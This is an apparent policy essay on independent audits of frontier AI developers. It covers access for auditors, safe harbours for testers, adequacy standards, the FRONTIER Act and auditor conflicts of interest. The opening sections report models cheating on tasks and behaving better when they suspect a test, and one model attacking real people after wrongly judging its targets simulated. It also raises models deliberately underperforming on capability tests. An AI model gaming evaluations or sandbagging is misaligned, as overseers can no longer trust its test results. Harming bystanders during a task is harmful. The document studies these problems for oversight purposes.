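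The effect may be larger in some newer models. The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. In the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

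Still, the effect could be large. Suppose an auditor runs the task ten times and fails the model if it cheats even once. The auditor will catch a model that cheats in 34% of runs about 98% of the time, but will catch one that cheats in 7% of runs only 52% of the time. With the invented values for p and f from the earlier calculation, the chance that a model that passes has a flaw rises from under 1% to about 11%.

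The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described its latest findings on the subject in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it acted differently as a result. If the model considers the possibility just as often with real customers, doing so can't help it much in telling a test from ordinary use.

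Anthropic's own measurements are more closely tied to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2 scored high for test awareness. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A high score means that readings of the model's internal state linked the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Outsiders therefore can't work out how it affects the detection rate.

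Testers sometimes give up on getting a clear answer. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Test awareness undermines a pass more than a fail, because bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a flaw even if the model believes that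 nothing is real.

### Kinds of access

An auditor who can only send questions to the public product has few ways of dealing with this problem. Other kinds of access help in different ways:

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | See how the product answers | A refusal may hide a dangerous ability |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Look for thoughts about tests, or plans to deceive | The model may not write everything down |
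| Versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to retrain the model | Find abilities and tendencies that safety training suppresses | The public version may behave differently |
| Model internals | Look for signs of unwritten test awareness, and suppress it | The signs may be hard to interpret |
| Training and computing records | Check how the company built the model and look for undisclosed training | The records may be incomplete |
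| Staff | Learn how people really make decisions | Staff may be wrong or guarded |

White-box access means access to a model's internals, including the patterns of numbers inside it as it produces an answer. Anthropic used it to study Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unwritten awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, and written awareness at only 0.8%. Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed most of this awareness. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness, and some kinds of misbehaviour then increased.

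Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get access to a model's internals by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that it knows it is being tested. It also wants them to have the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so better access would help its own work. But its request is hard to dismiss, because nobody could have done the o3 experiment without being able to edit the model's reasoning.

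Access to a model's internals is not enough on its own, because researchers are still working out how to read them and suppressing one pattern could disturb others. Written reasoning is much easier to follow, so *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urges developers to preserve it. But competition might push developers towards designs that no longer reason in readable words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

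Records and interviews don't depend on the model being unaware that it is being tested, so they become more valuable as models get better at detecting tests. They also help an auditor judge other evidence. For example, a safety report deserves more trust if its author had no bonus that depended on the release.

When a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count this against the company (an "adverse inference"), as is the practice in financial auditing.

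### Protecting the company's secrets

A leaked copy of a model could do far more damage than a bad audit. Commercial secrets are also at stake, such as the information about computing and training that Anthropic's update mentions. Rival developers may share an auditor, who could unintentionally pass ideas between them. Privacy rules also limit the sharing of some data, and export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

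Attackers also target auditors. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its computer systems. METR believes no sensitive information got out in either incident.

When auditors work at the company's offices or on its laptops, the company can also forbid them to take copies. But an auditor without copies may struggle to defend a conclusion a year later, so the company should have to preserve whatever the auditor relied on.

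A company can also restrict the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team. Mergers already use similar "clean teams", which see a rival's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could go further and split the work, so that the person who studies the model's biological abilities never learns how the company protects its data centres. This limits the damage one person can do, but the lead auditor may then have to sign a report that rests partly on evidence they haven't seen.

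Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor then depends on the summary being accurate, which is risky if the model under audit or a closely related one produced it. A sensible precaution would be to let one trusted person compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

Strict limits on what a report can publish make its conclusions harder for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's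 judgement on points where other experts might have disagreed. It would help to let a second independent expert or a public body read the full version, as an oversight body would at AAL-3.

### Safe harbours for testers

An auditor with a contract has the company's permission to attack its safeguards, but an independent researcher usually doesn't. A researcher testing whether a model will write working malware has to ask the model to write some, and the company may not be able to tell this request from a criminal's. It might close the researcher's account or even sue.

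*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI, reviews the policies, access rules and enforcement of seven major AI companies. It describes barriers that outside evaluators may face and proposes changes so that more people can take part.

A safe harbour is one such change. The law, or the company itself, promises not to punish people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. The argument for it is that strict terms of use deter careful researchers much more than criminals, who were going to break them anyway. Outsiders may also try things that neither the company nor its chosen auditor thought of. Auditors with contracts could benefit as well, since a company's permission does not protect them from criminal law if, for instance, a test makes the model produce illegal images. (Proposals to protect developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit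 also use the term "safe harbour", but they raise different problems.)

The main objection is that a safe harbour could open a liability gap, in which someone suffers harm and nobody has to compensate them. For example, a tester might get a model to write instructions for an attack and leave them on an unprotected laptop, and a thief might then use them. If the safe harbour covers everything the tester did, and the developer can show that the leak was not its fault, the victims may have nobody to sue except the thief. A broad safe harbour would also give testers less reason to be careful, and a real attacker who was caught could claim to have been doing research.

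Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours but want them targeted, conditional on established good practice, and written to avoid this gap. A law could avoid it by protecting testing while leaving testers liable if they handle the results negligently. Requiring testers to register beforehand would also stop most false claims to be doing research, but it would exclude amateurs who find a dangerous flaw by accident and want to report it.

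## The standards a developer is checked against

An auditor can check a company against the company's own framework, a judgement of what would be safe enough, or a standard written by someone else. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to hold back any model that completes more than half of 40 hacking exercises, with an hour for each. Its new model completes 15, so the safety committee approves the release. A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The test logs are in order, and the company passes. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The auditor doing this assessment allows ten hours for each exercise and adds better tools, as a serious criminal would. The same model now completes 31, which shows that the framework was too weak to stop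 the release of a dangerous model.

The company might also pass an audit against an outside standard for managing AI risk, because it has a written policy, a committee and a record of the decision.

Compliance audits can penalise the wrong company. A developer that promises 100 hours of testing per exercise and manages only 80 has broken its framework, even if it tested far more thoroughly than a rival that promised less and did what it promised. If audits check only compliance, developers do best by promising little. Audits still have to check compliance, because an excellent framework protects nobody if staff ignore it.

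Fathom campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that IVOs should examine the models themselves, with their own tools, and compares this to a crash test.

### The test in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would require both kinds of check:

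| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer substantially followed its own framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
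| Who does it | A competent third party | A licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

Under the bill, the level is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill gives no formula, but a natural reading is:

anticipated benefits > chance of a catastrophe × harm if it happens

Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion a year, and the only catastrophe anyone fears from it is an epidemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, which is roughly what American agencies use to assess regulations, the harm would be $10 trillion. An auditor who puts the yearly chance of the epidemic at 0.1% would calculate an expected harm of $10 billion a year and pass the model, while one who puts it at 0.5% would calculate $50 billion and fail it.

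Nobody can precisely measure the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe. If the only evidence were the model's record, an auditor would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.1%. Auditors would instead have to rely on indirect tests and expert opinion, and competent experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of five.

They could also disagree about the benefits. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, the new one may add only $1 billion of benefits, not $20 billion. The bill partly sets a baseline for risk by excluding information that people can already get from public sources other than AI models, but its definition has no similar baseline for benefits.

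On a literal reading, the test also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. With benefits of $500 billion, the same model could pass with almost a 5% yearly chance of killing a million people. The test also doesn't require cheap precautions once the benefits outweigh the expected harm. A $1 million filter that cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.05% would avoid $5 billion of expected harm, but the developer could leave it out and still pass. British workplace law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and that rule would almost certainly make the filter compulsory.

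It makes sense to count a model's benefits as well as its risks, because no useful model has zero risk. The government could make results more consistent by telling all IVOs which baseline to use and how to value a life. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include these rules. But each IVO would also propose its own benchmarks and methods, so without common rules, two licensed IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

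### Federal minimum standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would define adequacy more concretely, as meeting minimum federal standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* observes that state laws require developers to publish frameworks but don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate, and that developers can revise their own commitments at will.

Under ARI's plan, every framework would cover five areas:

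- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, including large influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each area, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are sufficient, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the authorities. The regulator would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, but make the final decision itself.

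In the hacking example, a federal standard might require at least ten hours per exercise. Assessors would then judge whether the framework is adequate mostly by comparing it with a published rule, and two assessors would probably agree. ARI would eventually let private verifiers check compliance, but it would never delegate the judgement of adequacy, because that judgement shapes the next round of standards.

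Under this plan, a regulator decides how much testing is enough. The decision is still difficult, and the regulator may know less about the newest models than the developers do. But unlike a developer writing its own framework, a regulator would have to make the decision in public and apply it to everyone.

### What existing standards certify

Three outside standards are prominent in late 2026, and none contains a limit on hacking ability that would have stopped the model in the example.

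ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certifier checks, for example, that the company has assigned responsibility to named people, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The company chooses which products or departments the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that scope before relying on the certificate.

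The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so in principle a developer that tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster and one that tolerates a 1-in-10 chance could both hold the certificate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group noticed this gap in early AI management standards, which covered how companies make and carry out decisions but not whether they should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. It wanted governments to set those aims because standards bodies lack the legitimacy to do so.

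A certificate for a management system leaves the model's behaviour largely unchecked. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) partly addresses this with a rubric that outside assessors use to grade both the process a team followed and the quality of the results.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary guidance in four parts called govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, a company assigns responsibility, works out where its system could do harm, tests for that harm and deals with what it finds. NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. A private firm could certify that a company follows the guidance, but the firm would have to choose the pass mark itself, and the certificate would not establish whether the company had tested hard enough or reduced the risk enough.

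NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports that many commenters in a US government consultation favoured self-assessment, ideally based on the NIST framework. The framework suits self-assessment because a team can adapt it to almost any system, but that flexibility makes it a poor basis for comparing two companies.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched it in 2025 together with insurance. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of the applicant's controls with regular technical tests, in which testers might try to trick an agent into leaking a customer's records.

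An AIUC-1 certificate therefore rests partly on evidence of how the product behaves. But it covers only that product. If a hospital's booking agent runs on a frontier model, the agent's certificate leaves unchecked what the model could do in other hands, how well its developer guards the stored copy, and what more dangerous versions the developer uses internally. (Europe is developing its own harmonised standards and has a code of practice for general-purpose models.)

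### Safety cases

A safety case requires the developer to argue that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and the assessor tries to find flaws in the argument. This avoids relying on a checklist, which a company can complete while its system still has a danger that nobody thought to list.

For the hacking model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't make a serious attack on a hospital materially more likely. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill, that its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it, or that monitoring would catch an attack in time. The developer would attach evidence for each argument, such as the results of the ten-hour tests. The assessor might object that the model could have done badly on the tests on purpose, or that the monitoring doesn't cover customers who run the model on their own computers.

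Setting out the argument also shows how quickly doubts accumulate. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a second argument of the same strength has unrelated weaknesses, the chance that both fail is about 0.23 × 0.23, or 5%. But if both assume that the model didn't hide its abilities, they could both fail because that assumption is wrong.

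Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But a safety case can be badly flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, and had missed serious dangers. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to make the same assumption.

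Safety cases also take more expertise to judge than checklists do, and they can be hard to compare. Someone still has to decide what "safe enough" means. It would be sensible to combine a short list of compulsory tests, which would make comparison possible, with a safety case for whatever the list misses.

### Whether to write standards early

Common standards would make audits easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum attributes some of the inconsistency in current assessments to the lack of technical standards for testing frontier models' abilities. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls for a shared basis for comparing results that doesn't replace existing ways of evaluating models. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes that a neutral technical agency, such as NIST, set the standards for mandatory audits, with advice from industry,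 academics and civil society.

Early standards could lock in weak methods. By June 2026, METR's set of tasks for measuring time horizons no longer gave a usable result for GPT-5.6 Sol. If lawmakers had written those tasks into a standard a few months earlier, auditors might have had to keep reporting a figure they didn't trust. Developers would also know exactly which tests to prepare for.

A formal standard can also make it look as if experts agree when they don't. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, points out that there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise. A buyer who sees a certificate from a respected standards body is unlikely to suspect that experts disagree.

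*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong post about New York's frontier AI law, accepts that no authoritative standard of adequacy exists. It proposes that legislators require assessments first and let a regulator write the minimum criteria later. Assessments could then start without waiting indefinitely for perfect standards, but the first ones would depend heavily on each assessor's opinion.

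The FRONTIER Act takes a flexible approach. An IVO would have to explain how it will keep its methods up to date, and would lose its licence if new technology made them obsolete. ARI prefers minimum standards that the regulator reviews periodically and that can never become less protective. That would stop developers from weakening their commitments under commercial pressure. But if a required test turns out to be useless, the regulator has to be able to drop it without a long argument over whether that lowers the standard.

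Standardising how auditors report their work looks safer for now than standardising the tests. Each report could give the model version, the hours and tools allowed, the number of attempts and what counted as success. In the hacking example, readers would see that the developer's tests allowed one hour per exercise and the second auditor's allowed ten.

### Which harms to include

Most industry proposals for outside assessment focus on catastrophic risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) warns that this focus may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

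The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophe so narrowly that it leaves out some large-scale harms. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight or evading human control. The definition would not cover 200 suicides if a chatbot contributed to them in separate conversations, or a hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million applicants.

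There are decent arguments for starting with narrow standards. Few people can assess whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and society can't learn from repeated catastrophes as it does from repeated small failures. Many everyday harms also depend on how a customer uses the model, so an auditor at the developer may not see them. Unfairness in a bank's lending system, for example, may be easier to find at the bank.

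But everyday harms are already happening, and auditors often have better data on them than on catastrophes. Leaving them out of an audit could also mislead people. A parent who hears that a chatbot's developer passed an independent safety audit will probably assume that the auditor considered children.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

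Auditors under that law compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. It blamed weak enforcement and a definition of the covered tools that employers could easily get around. Including everyday harms in an audit therefore achieves little if the law sets no standard for an acceptable result.

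A wider scope would also need auditors with different skills. CFR suggests pairing an organisation that has decades of experience in national security research, such as RAND, with one that knows civil rights, such as CDT. The two would need separate criteria and should probably publish separate conclusions, so that a good result on biological weapons couldn't make up for a bad one on discrimination.

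## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A strict standard achieves little if the auditor has an incentive to apply it leniently. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors of frontier AI currently rely on a mix of donations and payments from the developers.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years, so it has $1 million of future profit at stake. It finds a serious flaw in the developer's safeguards. If it reports the flaw plainly, there is a 40% chance that the developer will hire someone else, so honesty has an expected cost of 0.4 × $1 million = $400,000. If it softens the report, there is a 5% chance that the truth comes out, and fines, lawsuits and lost clients would then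 cost the firm $5 million. Softening has an expected cost of 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000, so a firm that cared only about money would soften the report. Honesty pays only if:

chance of discovery × cost of discovery > chance of losing the client × future profit from the client

Changing any of these numbers can change the answer:

| Situation | Expected cost of reporting the flaw | Expected cost of softening the report |
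|---|---|---|
| As above | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| The firm also sells the developer consulting, at a profit of $300,000 a year | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 10% | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| The developer cannot dismiss its auditor | $0 | $250,000 |

The numbers are invented, and many auditors would report the flaw even at a loss. But a developer that is free to choose its auditor can keep looking until it finds one that won't report it.

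An unpaid assessor can have the same problem, because it may want access to the developer's next model. Developers take part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this implicitly pressures assessors to avoid findings that could cost them future access. METR acknowledged a similar worry in its unpaid inquiry at OpenAI.

### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

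A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The threat of such a severe penalty probably failed to deter misconduct because getting caught seemed unlikely. The partners who handled Enron also gained personally from keeping the account, while the whole firm bore the risk.

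Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Before 2002, American accountants had largely regulated themselves. The PCAOB now inspects the biggest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors check the records of finished audits to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion, and the board publishes a report on each firm. In the example, such inspections raise the chance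 of discovery.

A compulsory fee on public companies and brokerages funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The fee totaled $306 million in 2026, of which public companies owed $280.3 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). A company can't lower its share by choosing a more lenient inspector. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must approve the board's budget (SEC, 2026, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*).

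### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figures for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and the next two firms come from Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, and those for all firms from the PCAOB itself:

| Share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
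|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | – | – | 33% |
| BDO | – | – | 34% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

Brokerage audits are worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

These are high rates for a profession that has had outside inspectors for two decades. But the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong, so an 8% rate doesn't mean that 8% of companies published false accounts. A figure that an auditor forgot to check may still be right. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits could be lower. The figures also don't reliably rank the best firms. The PCAOB found 3 deficient audits out of 64 at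 Deloitte and 8 out of 64 at KPMG, a gap that could well be due to chance.

The Big Four's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell to 8% in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, Kramer (2026), a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds of a random drop that large at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved quickly, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects leniency but admits that any answer is speculative, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

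A deficiency rate can fall because auditors improve or because inspectors become less strict, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. Any future inspectorate for AI auditors would have the same problem. It could let an outside team repeat a random sample of its inspections and publish how often their findings differed.

### Shopping for a rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks wanted high grades. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most favourable one. The agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed.

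Shopping of this kind can work even when every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each miss a serious flaw half the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer that hires one of them has a 50% chance of passing with the flaw. If it gets private opinions from all three and publishes only the most favorable, its chance is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin would make this much harder.

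There is also evidence that money affected ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. Their ratings differed more when the agency that companies paid plausibly had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay them up front. An agency could then earn something even if the bank disliked its rating, but the bank still chose which agency to hire next time. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) sees the same conflict in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

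### An experiment with polluting factories

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a different arrangement. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit, in which an auditor measured air and water pollution on three visits. The plants chose the auditors and paid them about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so auditors were probably skipping measurements.

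The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

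Auditors under the old system routinely falsified their readings. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of readings were above it. The auditors had reported most readings as just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings might have attracted attention.

Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better people can't explain the result.

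Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). This finding is less secure than the one about honesty, because the fall came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for going slightly over a limit. It made such threats in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Plants apparently cut pollution where an accurate report was likely to lead to a penalty.

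The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

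The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, but weaker evidence for any particular way of choosing and paying them in AI, where the market is tiny and the measurements are much harder.

At least 34 audit firms took part in each year of the study, so a plant could not easily guess which one it would get. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, the developer can cultivate good relations with all of them, and each auditor knows it will soon work with the same developer again. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a concentrated market can give auditors more reason to protect their reputations, but they add that recent American history shows this incentive isn't enough without a regulator.

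Repeating 20% of audits would also provide little scrutiny in a small market. If developers undergo ten audits a year between them, only two would be repeated. But with so few audits, a public body could afford to repeat part of every one.

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same place with the same technology, usually within a couple of weeks. No such procedure exists for measuring a model's tendency to deceive people, so two honest auditors could easily disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the checker might then reward auditors for using familiar tests instead of good ones. These checks would suit factual questions better, such as whether the company ran the tests it describes and whether the logs match the report.

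Auditors spent only about a day on each visit to a plant, but an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business is expensive. A three-year term, for example, would avoid paying for that learning every year, though it would also give the auditor and developer more time to become friendly.

### Rules for auditors whom developers still pay

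The simplest rule forbids fees that depend on the result. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, already includes it. The rule prevents the most obvious abuse, a bonus for a pass, but it has the same weakness as Cuomo's agreement, because an auditor with a fixed fee can still hope that a favorable report will bring more work.

Limiting the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client would reduce that hope. Accountants often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, at equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and there may be too few developers for that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

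Large accounting firms could easily meet the limit because most of their income comes from elsewhere, but they also have more consulting to sell. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls it a serious conflict of interest when the same people act as auditors and consultants. Banning the combination seems right, although developers would lose some of the few outsiders who could help them fix the problems an audit finds.

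Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate, so that none stays with one developer for too long. Gujarat's old system barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. Rotation ends close relationships between auditors and clients, but the next auditor may still want to please the client.

Cooling-off rules make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. An auditor who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason to be lenient, and one who left the developer last year may be judging their own work. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions for AI.

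Only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised organisations that assess frontier AI, and making former employees wait a long time before they can audit a developer would exclude some of the people who know it best. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer. A former employee with $2 million of shares could lose far more from a damaging report than they would earn from the audit. But some former employees can't sell their shares quickly because many AI companies are private.

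### Taking the choice or the bill away from developers

Bolder proposals change who picks the auditor, who pays, or both:

| Proposal | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, voluntarily |
| Levy | Whoever the law names | Developers, by law |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums |
| Public assignment | A public body | Developers or the public |

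Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent non-profit that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. The money would comfortably cover several AAL-2 audits a year, at roughly $1 million or more each.

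The fund would protect an assessor against the loss of one client, but the developers could still withdraw their money together, and might do so if they all came to dislike the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want to punish companies that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund has few ways to punish anyone. The fund could be a quick way to start. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, which would give an industry body influence over the fund while the fund is setting its rules.

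A compulsory levy would stop developers from withdrawing their funding. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small one could pay for many more audits. But if each developer can spend the money on an auditor of its choice, it can still shop for a lenient one. A levy also gives power to whoever controls the budget. The PCAOB's fee fell by 18% in 2026, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817. Legislators could write the rate of an AI levy into law so that a hostile official couldn't easily cut it.

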